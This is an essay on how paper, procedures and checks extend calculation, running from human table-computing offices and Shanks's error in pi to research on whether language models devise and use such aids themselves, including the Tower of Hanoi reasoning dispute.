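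The effect on planning also showed up when Zhang and Norman added a fourth rule, which ruled out some arrangements and so left fewer moves to choose from. Students who had memorised all the rules took 1.8 times the minimum number of moves with four rules, compared with 2.7 times with three. Zhang and Norman suggest that these students were too busy remembering rules to plan much, so they did better when they had fewer choices.

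Layout matters even when it has no rules built into it. In another experiment, 36 students solved versions of the puzzle in which position, size or colour carried the information. They were faster and made fewer errors with the position version. Written arithmetic also relies on position, since a digit's column determines its value. Zhang and Norman point out that 73 × 27 is much easier than LXXIII × XXVII, although the numbers are the same.

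### The costs of relying on aids

Psychologists call all this cognitive offloading. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) defines it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as setting a reminder on a phone or tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture. Norman thought that an aid often changes the task instead of strengthening the person. In an example from *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a shopping list lets people recognise the items instead of recalling them, without giving anyone a larger memory.

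People are not always good at deciding when to use an aid. Risko and Gilbert note in the highlights of their review, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Using the Outside World to Save on Brainpower*, that people often misjudge their own abilities and may therefore offload too much or too little. For example, someone who is overconfident about mental arithmetic may not write the calculation down.

People also tend to trust what they have stored. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, experimenters secretly inserted items into lists that people had saved. People rarely noticed and often came to remember the inserted items as real. People who rely on a list and then lose it also remember less of it than people who knew from the start that they would not have it.

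In a long calculation, trusting a wrong figure is the more serious problem, so the offices that produced mathematical tables needed ways to catch errors before anyone used the figures.

### De Prony's calculators

In the early 1790s, the French revolutionary government wanted new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions to go with its decimal units, which divided a right angle into 100 parts instead of 90. It gave the job to Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who ran the national land survey. The job was far too large for a few mathematicians, so he took an idea from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker did one small part of the work. David Alan Grier tells the story in *When Computers Were Human* (2005), whose title uses "computer" in its original sense of a person who computes.

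Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed early mechanical computers, described the arrangement in 1832. Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight planners, who also knew a good deal of mathematics, turned the formulas into starting numbers and instructions. Sixty to eighty workers then did the calculations using only addition and subtraction.

This was possible because of the method of differences. A table of cubes is a simple example:

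| Number | Cube | First difference | Second difference | Third difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 |
| 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 6 |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 64 | 61 | 30 | 6 |

The planner supplies the top row and the column of sixes. Every other entry is the sum of the entry above it and the entry to the right of that one. The worker gets 8 from 1 + 7, 19 from 7 + 12, and 18 from 12 + 6. Three additions produce each new cube, and the worker never needs to multiply or even know what a cube is. Logarithms don't have a constant difference at any level, but over a short stretch some of their higher differences change so little that treating them as constant doesn't affect the digits that matter. The planners therefore had to work out a new starting row at regular intervals.

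Errors spread quickly in a table like this. If a worker makes a second difference too large by 1, every later second difference is also too large, and the cube a hundred rows further down is wrong by 4,950. This rapid growth also makes errors easy to spot. A planner can calculate the value at the end of a stretch directly and compare it with the worker's last row. If they agree, the rows in between are very probably right. Babbage noted that the planners could check the work without redoing it or even reading all of it.

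About nine in ten of the workers knew no arithmetic beyond addition and subtraction. Babbage reported that they usually made fewer mistakes than colleagues who knew more. He didn't give figures, and the better-educated workers may have had harder sheets. Still, one would expect this result from Turing's account of calculation.

De Prony also had everything calculated twice, and the results filled 17 large manuscript volumes. Comparing two sets catches most random slips, but it misses errors that come from both sets starting with the same wrong row. The government never printed the tables in full, so they didn't get the testing that thousands of users give a published book.

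### The Mathematical Tables Project

The Works Progress Administration, which created jobs for unemployed Americans during the Great Depression, opened a similar office, the Mathematical Tables Project, in New York in 1938. It employed about 450 people at its largest. Many had little schooling, and at first they had very few calculating machines. Arnold Lowan, a physicist, ran the project, and the mathematician Gertrude Blanch planned the calculations.

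Blanch divided the workers into groups by operation. Most did only addition or subtraction, while smaller groups did multiplication and long division. Negative numbers were difficult for people who had never learned the rules for them, so the workers wrote positive numbers in black and negative numbers in red. A poster showed that black plus black makes black and red plus red makes red. If a sum mixed the two colours, the worker passed the sheet to another group. Like Zhang and Norman's coffee cups, the coloured pencils made a rule visible, so nobody had to remember it.

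The project's first book was a table of the first ten powers of every whole number from 1 to 1,000, and more than two dozen volumes followed. Workers repeated calculations, and the worksheets included totals and other relations that had to agree. The method of differences also served as a check when the planners ran it in reverse, starting from the finished values and subtracting each from the next. Suppose a table of cubes has 65 where it should have 64:

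```
Cubes                 1     8    27    65   125   216   343
First differences        7    19    38    60    91   127
Second differences         12    19    22    31    36
Third differences              7     3     9     5
```

The last row should contain only sixes. An error of 1 in the table has disturbed four entries, two of them by 3, so a small mistake becomes more obvious with each round of subtraction. The person checking doesn't need to know any of the right answers, and can run the same test on the printer's proofs to find typesetting mistakes. But a wrong formula can produce a perfectly smooth table, and this check wouldn't detect the error.

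Many scientists doubted that a jobs programme could produce reliable tables, but the project's volumes became known for having unusually few errors. Reputation is weaker evidence than an error count, since users find only the mistakes they run into. But scientists and engineers used these tables heavily, and from 1943 a specialist journal collected the errors that readers found in published tables. During the Second World War the project also calculated navigation tables for the US Navy. Milton Abramowitz and Irene Stegun, who had both worked on the project, later edited the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* (1964), one of the most widely used reference works in applied mathematics.

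Both offices are strong evidence that people with weak arithmetic can get reliable results from paper and procedures. But those results came from each office as a whole. A worker who could only add would not have known what to do with a formula for a logarithm, so someone else had to choose the method, write the worksheets and design the checks.

The workers may still have been able to learn the rest. Blanch arranged lunchtime mathematics classes for those who wanted them, and someone who agrees with Deutsch would expect that any worker could have become a planner with enough time and interest. The tables aren't evidence either way, because the offices were set up to produce them whether or not the workers could learn to plan.

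### Errors that lasted for decades

William Shanks, who ran a boarding school in the north of England, worked mostly alone. In 1853 he published the number π to 607 decimal places, and in 1873 he extended it to 707. He used a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

π = 16 arctan(1/5) − 4 arctan(1/239)

Each arctangent is the sum of an endless series of shrinking terms:

arctan(1/5) = 1/5 − 1/(3 × 5³) + 1/(5 × 5⁵) − …

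For 607 places of pi, the two series together need more than 500 terms, and Shanks had to work out hundreds of digits for many of them. By a rough count, he wrote more than 300,000 digits before he could add up the terms.

Shanks's value of π is correct to 527 decimal places, but the 528th is wrong, which makes all the later ones worthless. He didn't find the mistake when he extended the calculation twenty years later, and in 1937 a science museum in Paris put all 707 digits on the wall of a room devoted to π. D. F. Ferguson discovered the error in the mid-1940s, more than ninety years after Shanks first published it, when he calculated π again with a different formula.

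Shanks was careful, and very few people could write so many digits with so few mistakes. His former teacher, William Rutherford, had separately calculated about 440 places, which agreed with Shanks's, but the error lay in the later digits, which only Shanks had worked out. Checking those would have taken months or years, and they had no practical use, so nobody did it until desk calculators made the work faster.

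The mathematician Augustus De Morgan did notice that Shanks's 607 places contained only 44 sevens, when about 61 would be normal. The link to Shanks's error was mostly a coincidence, because most of the shortage is in π itself. The first 500 decimal places, which Shanks got right, contain only 36 sevens. A check can raise suspicion for the wrong reason, and the only way to find out is to do the calculation again.

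Ferguson then calculated pi to 710 places with a desk calculator. In 1947 the American mathematician John Wrench and Levi Smith published 808 places using Machin's formula, and Ferguson found an error near the 723rd place. The following year Ferguson and Wrench published a corrected value together. They had used different formulas, so a slip in one calculation was not repeated in the other.

Errors were also common in working tables, where they could be dangerous because sailors used the tables to find their position at sea. In 1834 the science writer Dionysius Lardner reported that the published correction lists for forty volumes of mathematical tables included more than 3,700 errors, and he assumed there were others that nobody had found. Lardner was promoting Babbage's calculating machine, so he had a reason to make human calculators look bad, but the publishers themselves had acknowledged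 the errors he counted. Some of the corrections were wrong too. One correction to a table of logarithms had to be corrected, and that second correction was also wrong.

Many tables also shared errors because their publishers had copied from one another. Babbage found that six mistakes in a 1628 table of logarithms had reappeared over the next two centuries in other tables, including one printed in China. A reader who compared several of these tables would not have found the mistakes, because the tables agreed.

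Having two people do the same work helps only if they do it separately. The British *Nautical Almanac*, which began in the 1760s, sent the same calculations to two people who worked at home, then had a third person compare the results. Around 1770 its editor, Nevil Maskelyne, discovered that two calculators had been copying from each other, and he dismissed them. Lardner wrote that even people who worked separately often made exactly the same mistake, which made a wrong figure look as trustworthy as a right one. Repeated errors also made voting fail in Pushkin and Abbé's puzzles.

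Shanks and the best table offices differed more in whether someone checked the results by another method than in how careful the workers were. The check could use a second formula, a value calculated directly at the end of a stretch, or the differences between neighbouring entries. All of these took extra work, and someone had to understand the mathematics well enough to choose them.

### How people came to have long multiplication

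The method used for 4,738 × 6,295 also came from other people. It depends on decimal place-value numerals, which mathematicians in India developed. Around 825 al-Khwarizmi, a scholar in Baghdad whose name gave us the word "algorithm", wrote a book on calculating with them. People usually calculated on a board covered in dust or sand, rubbing out digits as they went. This saved space but erased the working, so nobody could check it for mistakes afterwards.

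In Damascus in about 952, al-Uqlidisi explained how to adapt the methods to ink and paper, so that nothing had to be rubbed out. The numerals spread to Europe through Latin translations and through Fibonacci's *Liber Abaci* (1202), which also taught casting out nines as a check. Luca Pacioli's textbook of 1494 described eight ways to multiply, one of which is essentially the layout that schools teach today.

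A child who learns long multiplication in a few weeks is using several centuries of work by people in different countries. The child gets the numerals, the columns, the order of the steps and the multiplication table ready-made. Some children invent short cuts for small sums, but that is very different from inventing place value.

An inherited method can also stop people from looking for a better one. In 1960 Andrey Kolmogorov, one of the century's leading mathematicians, conjectured at a Moscow seminar that no method could multiply two n-digit numbers in substantially fewer than n² steps. Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, proved him wrong within about a week.

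Karatsuba's method splits each number in half, so that 4,738 becomes 47 and 38, and 6,295 becomes 62 and 95. The school method would multiply each half of one number by each half of the other, making four products. Karatsuba needed only three:

```
47 × 62                           =  2,914
38 × 95                           =  3,610
(47 + 38) × (62 + 95) = 85 × 157  = 13,345

13,345 − 2,914 − 3,610            =  6,821

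2,914 × 10,000                    = 29,140,000
6,821 × 100                       =    682,100
3,610                             =      3,610
                                    ----------
                                    29,825,710
```

Here the extra additions cancel out the small saving. But the same trick works on each of the smaller products, so the advantage grows with the length of the numbers. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes about 27 single-digit products instead of 64. Every step uses arithmetic that al-Uqlidisi's readers already knew, yet as far as historians know, people multiplied on paper for about a thousand years before anyone found the trick.

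## Whether AI systems find and use aids by themselves

Language models learn long multiplication too, from the many explanations in their training text, but they may not use it when they need to. To get 4,738 × 6,295 right without help, a model has to notice that answering at once will probably fail, choose or devise a procedure, keep its notes correct, read them at the right moment, and catch its own mistakes.

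Researchers often supply some of these aids. For example, MAKER's prompt contained the strategy, and the software around Qiao and colleagues' agent made it work through one operator at a time. A good result is evidence of what a model can do by itself only on the parts that nobody supplied.

### Learning multiplication from answers alone

The simplest way to teach a transformer multiplication is to show it many problems with their answers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) tried this with a two-layer transformer and about 80,000 pairs of four-digit numbers. The model got fewer than 1% of new products exactly right, and a twelve-layer version did no better.

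The transformer wrote its answers from right to left, so that it could deal with the carries in order. It soon learned the last two digits and the leading one, and later the third from the right, but it never learned the four in between. For 4,738 × 6,295, these are the products that each digit needs:

| Place, from the right | Products in this column | Running sum, with carry | Digit | Learned? |
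|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8×5 | 40 | 0 | Yes |
| 2 | 8×9, 3×5 | 91 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 8×2, 3×9, 7×5 | 87 | 7 | Yes |
| 4 | 8×6, 3×2, 7×9, 4×5 | 145 | 5 | No |
| 5 | 3×6, 7×2, 4×9 | 82 | 2 | No |
| 6 | 7×6, 4×2 | 58 | 8 | No |
| 7 | 4×6 | 29 | 9 | No |
| 8 | None | 2 | 2 | Yes |

Because of the carries, the fourth digit depends on ten products, and later digits depend on even more. Training improves a model through many small adjustments that should each reduce its error a little. Once this transformer had learned the easy digits, small adjustments no longer helped with the rest, and it stopped improving.

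Bai and colleagues then trained an identical transformer on examples with the partial products and running totals written between the question and the answer. After each pass through the examples, they deleted eight more tokens from the start of this working. Once none was left, the transformer had to answer at once, and it got all 1,000 test products right.

They found something like note-taking inside this transformer. As it reads the problem, its first layer combines pairs of digits, one from each number, and stores information about their product at its current position in the text. When it writes a digit of the answer, its second layer looks back at the positions that hold the products it needs. For the 7 in 29,825,710, it would find 7×5 at one position, and 8×2 and 3×9 at another. The transformer that had seen only answers had no such mechanism.

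A third transformer never saw any written working, but its training also rewarded part of the network for predicting the running sums in the table. It got 99% of products right. So two layers are enough to multiply four-digit numbers without writing out steps, and the first transformer failed because it didn't find the method during training. Larger models may find it more easily, since Bai and colleagues cite a two-billion-parameter model that reached 95% after ordinary training on multiplication. But their own transformers succeeded only because people who already knew how to multiply had chosen which intermediate results to teach.

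### How well current models multiply

General-purpose models have seen far more than multiplication problems, and many of them can reason in writing before they answer. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compares the same models with written reasoning off or at its minimum, and with as much as they allow. A product counted as right if its first 15 significant digits were right:

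| Model | Little or no written reasoning | Maximum written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.6% | 27.8% |

The researchers chose the setting, but each model produced its own working. The models performed about equally badly without that working, and differed mainly in how much it helped.

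Newer models do much better. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 multiplications right in an informal test called *LLM Mental Math*. One of the problems was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which no model had solved in May 2025, possibly because the answer key was wrong. The expected answer was computed in JavaScript, which rounds whole numbers that large. Bai and colleagues note that some commercial models that multiply correctly may be using a tool.

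*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) tested ten models on 220 problems: sums of 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. Each model could write up to 32,768 tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol got 217 right, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 207. Their only errors were in sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Five models with openly available parameters got between 149 and 199 right, and they mostly failed by running out of tokens.

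Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, got 23 right when it answered without written reasoning and only 3 with it. Writing things down can evidently hurt a model that does it badly. But after extra training, the same model got all 220 right in Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, where software lays out the problem on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time. The model returns a digit, a carry and the next operation, and the software records these and moves to the next cells.

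This works because the model can only receive 2,446 different views of the grid. Mohsenvand trained it on all of them and then checked every one, much as Schuurmans checked his 29 prompts, so the results are exact for numbers of any length if the software is correct. If the model could also read its earlier steps, as in ordinary written reasoning, no finite number of tests could guarantee exact results at every length.

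Sketchpad is strong evidence that procedures and paper can make up for very weak arithmetic, but the model did not find these aids by itself. Mohsenvand supplied the procedures, the grid and the training, without which the model passed only 12 of the 2,446 views.

### Noticing that an aid is needed

A model with a code interpreter can use a program to do arithmetic, if it chooses to. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested this using only the prompt "What is A + B?", with numbers of up to 100 digits. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and other models without code execution became much less accurate as the numbers got longer, and most already got a noticeable share of the sums wrong at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did better, because it usually wrote a short Python script to add the numbers. Google had supplied the interpreter, but the prompt didn't mention it, so the model itself chose to use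 it.

A model that runs code to do a sum may have noticed a weakness in its own arithmetic, or it may just have a habit from training of running code whenever it sees a sum. Better evidence that it noticed a weakness would be that it uses code more often for the sums it would otherwise get wrong.

The results for counting were less encouraging. *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zorzi and Testolin, 2025) tested whether five models could count how many times a letter or word appeared in a list, or write one a given number of times, with numbers from 10 to 100. One prompt told the models to count explicitly and keep track by writing numbers or other marks, while another gave no advice about method.

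Some models counted well when the prompt told them to count, especially when they were writing a list rather than counting an existing one. Without that instruction, none of them counted systematically, even though it would have helped and the prompt asked them to be as accurate as they could. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro usually came close to the right number, which suggests that they were estimating. These are 2025 models, and later ones may do better.

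Designers can also train a model to choose when to ask for help. Mohsenvand made a version of the small Qwen model that holds ordinary conversations and calls the grid when a reply needs exact arithmetic. It stayed within two points of the original model on tests of general knowledge and following instructions, but the training lowered its score on new school maths problems by 5.8 points.

GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors show why this skill still matters for the strongest models. It had plenty of tokens left for a second attempt, but it gave three wrong sums in the same form as its right ones, so a user could not have told from the answers which ones to check.

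### Choosing or devising a procedure

Telling a model which procedure to use doesn't guarantee that the model can carry it out. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B, an older model, whether all the numbers in a list were positive. One version of the prompt also included a procedure: assume that they are, read from left to right, and change the answer to "false" on reaching a counterexample. This helped with short and medium lists, but accuracy still collapsed as the lists got longer.

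*Give the Model a Finger* (2026) found a similar result in models that can read pictures. The models counted up to four objects accurately without any special method. For larger numbers, the researchers gave them a routine of pointing to each object, as children do, and the harness supplied the fixed counting order. The routine helped only the models that could point precisely. When models lost track, they usually skipped an object and rarely counted one twice.

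Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, showed 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas in between, and asked how many there were, without giving them a procedure. For each model they found the row length beyond which it usually got the exact number wrong. The median was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Across models from successive years, the median grew only 1.6-fold, while context windows grew about eightyfold.

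A person with a pencil could count thousands of items by crossing them off. The 77 models that Dai and Fan tested couldn't mark the row they were reading or run code, but they could write out their reasoning. Turning written reasoning on produced a median change in performance of zero, although the typical model used 224 times as many tokens.

Dai and Fan's explanation is that a note is useful only if the reader can tell what it refers to. In the cup puzzle, a model can write "after the third swap: E D B A C" and later find the fourth swap in the list. When a model counts a row of identical letters, the note "37 so far" doesn't show which letter was the 37th. On a similar puzzle about swapped objects, written reasoning let 12 of 13 models follow longer histories, typically 4.6 times as long. In the same comparison, counting capacity increased by a factor of only 1.07.

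When Dai and Fan asked two models to copy rows exactly, both started making mistakes after a few hundred items, so copying a row and numbering each item is unlikely to solve the problem for longer rows. Another model tried counting in groups but kept recounting until it ran out of tokens, and reasoning lowered its capacity by 40%. Dai and Fan found no prompt that did better than just asking the question.

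This is good evidence that models often fail to devise a workable method for a new obstacle, even one that a child could overcome with a pencil. It is weaker evidence about what they could do with better tools, because a one-line program would solve the task. The result also depends on the format. One leading model counted 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs.

### Keeping notes and using them

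In longer tasks, a model often has the information it needs in its records but doesn't act on it. An agent may read a requirement at the start and then break it while fixing an unrelated bug, or retry a command that it has already seen fail. *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "behavioral state decay" and points out that it can happen even when the information is still in the context window, so a larger memory doesn't necessarily help.

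They added a second model to take notes for the first. At fixed intervals it does the following:

1. It reads the latest steps and updates its notes on requirements, facts about the environment, and what the agent has tried.
2. It decides whether any of these notes should affect the agent's next action.
3. If so, it sends a short reminder. Otherwise, it does nothing.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate rose from 37.6% to 45.9% on a test of command-line work, and from 55.0% to 61.8% on a test of customer service, when Claude Opus 4.6 took notes for it. Opus 4.6 is the stronger model, so some of this gain may come from a better model looking over the work. But Opus 4.6 also gained about 2.5 points on each test when it took notes for itself in the same way.

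Occasional reminders worked better than showing the agent all the notes or reminding it every time. Knowing when to read a note is therefore a separate skill, which these agents seem to partly lack. Wu and colleagues' system supplied it by having a separate model consider at regular intervals whether the agent needed a note.

Some questions require an agent to go through its whole history and add up the results, not just find the right note. For example, someone may ask how many times it opened each kind of object. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, gave Qwen3-32B a complete record of 150 steps and asked it how often each type of action occurred. It got five of the eight counts wrong. In a larger test with the full history in view, accuracy fell from 100% when there were 14 events to count to 80% when there were 53. Telling the model to list the steps,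 or using a model built for reasoning, didn't remove the decline.

The TallyMem system has a program do the counting. The system keeps a table with one row for each step. When a question arrives, the model describes which rows to select and what to do with them, and the program carries this out. On questions about events whose number the researchers knew from the raw logs, this raised accuracy from 82.8% to 93.8%. On a broader test of agents' histories, accuracy rose only from 69.8% to 71.1%, because most of those questions involve little or no counting. The largest group of remaining errors came from the model describing the wrong events. The designers supplied the table and the counting, but the model still had to interpret the question.

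A model's own notes can also mislead it. In 2025, a developer outside Google built a harness that let Gemini 2.5 Pro play *Pokémon Blue*. The harness gave the model information about the state of the game. The full history was far too long for the model's context window, so the model summarised its progress and set itself goals. It finished the game after more than 800 hours, and a second run with an improved harness took about half as long.

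At one point in the game, guards block the road until the player brings them a drink. In a later remake the drink is tea, which doesn't exist in the original. Gemini wrongly concluded that it needed the tea and spent many hours looking for it. The people who set up the harness could make the model keep notes but couldn't ensure that the notes were accurate. Google's technical report calls the worst form of this problem "context poisoning": a false belief about the game gets into the summaries and goals, and the model keeps acting on it.

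### Correcting mistakes without help

Reviewing its own work may not reliably help a model catch errors like this, though many early researchers expected it to. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that when nothing outside the model indicated whether an answer was right, asking it to review its reasoning often failed to improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks, finds that later work has qualified this result without overturning it. Some studies report that models can correct themselves in narrower circumstances, such as when the prompt makes them verify the key conditions in a problem. Another study separated self-correction into detecting, locating and fixing errors, and found that being good at detecting errors didn't predict being good at fixing them.

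The same study found that a weaker model fixed a larger share of its errors than a stronger one. GPT-3.5 got 66% of problems right at first and then fixed 26.8% of its errors, while the most accurate model got 94% right and fixed 16.7%. For every 100 problems, that gives:

| | GPT-3.5 | Most accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 66 | 94 |
| Wrong at first | 34 | 6 |
| Errors fixed on review | About 9 | About 1 |

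One proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they make lie deeper in the reasoning and are harder to find by rechecking. The stronger model's figure is also less certain because it is based on far fewer errors.

The table also shows why a review can make a good model worse. The wrong answers aren't marked, so the model reviews the right ones too and may change some of them to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 could spoil almost 14% of its right answers before the review did more harm than good. The stronger model has much less to gain, so spoiling just over 1% would cancel the benefit.

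Chen and colleagues report better results when a model can rely on something besides its own judgement. Software can detect a failed command and send the agent to a routine for handling it, as a program does with unexpected input. A system that writes database queries can generate several and compare them, although, like voting, this misses mistakes the queries share. Testing the query on known data would catch some of those. In each case, someone other than the model usually has to set up the check.

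Outside feedback is even more important when a model builds aids for later use. Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game *Minecraft*, wrote small programs for tasks in the game and kept a library of the ones that worked, so it could reuse them in later tasks. The library was useful only if the agent could tell which programs had worked. The designers provided the library, but the language model wrote the programs in it, which makes Voyager a better example of self-made aids than most of the systems above.

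## The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, a team at Apple reported that several language models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with a few discs but almost never with more than eight. The models could write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, and in some runs the prompt contained a method for solving the puzzle. If procedures, paper and time are enough, the models should have solved the larger puzzles too. Some readers concluded that the models can't reason, while others thought the test was flawed.

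### What Apple's team tested

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

| Puzzle | Task | Size at which success collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs to another peg | 7 or 8 discs (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap two groups of checkers along a row | 4 checkers a side (24 moves) |
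| River Crossing | Take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | About 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without written reasoning, and did the same with two DeepSeek models, R1 and V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and none of the models had tools. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and had to answer with a complete list of moves. Software carried out the moves and rejected the whole answer if any move was illegal or the pieces ended up in the wrong place. The solution didn't have to be the shortest.

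Models without written reasoning did as well as or better than models that wrote out their reasoning on the smallest puzzles, and used fewer tokens. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but no model solved any of the largest ones. The first mistake usually came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 needed for eight discs, and within the first 100 of the 1,023 needed for ten.

The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, until they neared the size at which their success rate collapsed. They then began to write less, although most had used only a small part of the length they were allowed. They also sometimes wrote far more than an easy puzzle needed. On one two-disc puzzle, Claude found the three-move solution and then went over it six more times.

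The researchers then added a method to the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, it was the standard recursive one, which solves a puzzle by first solving a smaller version of it:

```
To move n discs from peg A to peg C:
    if n is 1, move the disc from A to C and stop
    move the top n − 1 discs from A to B
    move the remaining disc from A to C
    move the n − 1 discs from B to C
```

This made almost no difference, and the models still failed at about the same size.

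### Why the failure looks serious

A reasoner that can't solve a new puzzle may only lack the right idea, but these models were given the method. Turing's argument requires only that a reasoner can carry out small, explicit steps. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the study's two lead authors, told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the team was claiming the models failed even when they only had to follow the steps, not that people have no limits.

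Marcus says in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that a computer program solved the Tower of Hanoi in 1957 and that a patient seven-year-old can learn it. He accepts that many adults make mistakes with eight discs, but says this is why people invented computers. He wants artificial general intelligence to combine human adaptability with a computer's reliability, so he doesn't think human mistakes excuse a machine's. He also argues that people often fail because they run out of memory, which shouldn't happen to a model with gigabytes of it.

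Marcus has argued since 1998 that neural networks do well on problems like those they trained on and badly on others. Models' results on two puzzles fit this claim. They could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong around the fourth move of River Crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing examples with more than a few people are rare on the web.

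The most damaging example is a River Crossing puzzle with two pairs, which takes only five moves to solve. The prompt included a correct solution to this puzzle to show the answer format, so Claude could have copied it, but in one printed attempt it got the puzzle wrong. In its reasoning, Claude rejected three legal openings because it thought they broke the rule about agents, then settled on an answer that did break the rule and called it correct. One attempt doesn't show how often this happens, but a five-move answer is too short for its length to have caused the failure.

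### Whether the answers would fit

Many critics blamed the limit on how much a model can write. The best-known version was Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which estimates that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write. That gives:

| Discs | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
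| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 10.5 million |

A model limited to 64,000 tokens can't write out a solution for 13 discs. The Apple study originally tested puzzles with up to 20 discs, so the critics were right about the largest ones. The revised version leaves out puzzles with more than 12 discs.

But the limit doesn't explain the failures at eight discs. Even at 100 tokens of working per move, a model would need only 25,500 tokens. At ten discs it would need 102,300, so a model that checked every move that carefully could run out of tokens. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus makes the same objection about eight discs, though he agrees that the researchers should have dealt with the limit.

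In the first version, Lawsen calculated that models would run out of space at six or seven discs, which would have matched the results. This assumed that a model repeats the whole list of moves after every step. Readers pointed out that models don't do this, and Lawsen accepted in the corrected version that models fail well before they run out of space.

Lawsen later said that he had meant the paper, which credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, as a joke. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes a post in which Lawsen calls it "obvious satire" that many people couldn't tell from serious work. The Decoder reports that he also said it was full of errors. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, uses this against people who were still sharing it. But Lawsen's intent doesn't make the paper's arguments wrong, and its point about River Crossing turned out to be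 correct.

### Small errors or a change of method

Another possible cause is the accumulation of small errors. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time, which is what one would expect if it got about one move in 150 wrong. At that error rate, its chances would be:

| Discs | Moves | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 66% |
| 7 | 127 | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 18% |
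| 9 | 511 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.1% |

Each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, constant error rate per move is enough to bring the success rate close to zero within two or three more discs. If R1 had a 3% chance of solving the nine-disc puzzle, there would be a more than 40% chance that all 25 attempts failed. Its collapse at nine discs can therefore be explained without a sudden loss of ability.

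Shojaee and colleagues reject a related explanation, that models fail because their software picks each token partly at random. When they turned the randomness off, R1 failed at eight discs instead of nine. This shows that random choices weren't the main cause, but a model can still make mistakes when it always picks the most likely token.

Claude's success rate fell too sharply for a constant error rate per move to explain. According to Marcus, it solved the puzzle less than 80% of the time with seven discs and almost never with eight. At a constant error rate, 80% success with seven discs would mean 64% with eight, and even 60% would mean 36%.

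Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, quotes an anonymous X user who repeated the experiment and found a possible explanation. Above about seven discs, Claude stopped working through each move and instead described the puzzle and the method, then listed the moves directly. Because it no longer wrote down where the discs were, it had to work out the current position from all the earlier moves to choose the next one.

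### An hour's problem in five minutes

The economist Kevin Bryan, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, says that models stop working through the steps with plenty of tokens left because companies train them to give approximate answers or use rules of thumb. He compares this to what a person would probably do if given five minutes for a problem that takes an hour with pen and paper. On his account, the companies could let their models reason for much longer, but people outside can't, because the versions available to them are trained not to "overthink".

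The software engineer Sean Goedecke found some support for this in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In *The illusion of "The Illusion of Thinking"* (2025), he reports giving R1 the puzzle with ten discs. It correctly worked out that the solution takes 1,023 moves, then wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible" and looked for a shortcut, but didn't find one. He argues that the test therefore measures the model's ability to carry out the steps when there are a few discs, but its ability to find a way to avoid them when there are ten.

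Lawrence Chan of METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, goes further. In a post quoted by The Decoder, he says that writing less when a task requires thousands of error-prone steps is a sign of good judgement. His argument would be more convincing if the models had then reported that they couldn't give a reliable answer. Some did stop openly, such as one quoted in Lawsen's paper that wrote out part of the pattern and a note that it was stopping to keep the answer short. But a model that submits a wrong list of moves as its solution shows poor judgement, whatever the reason.

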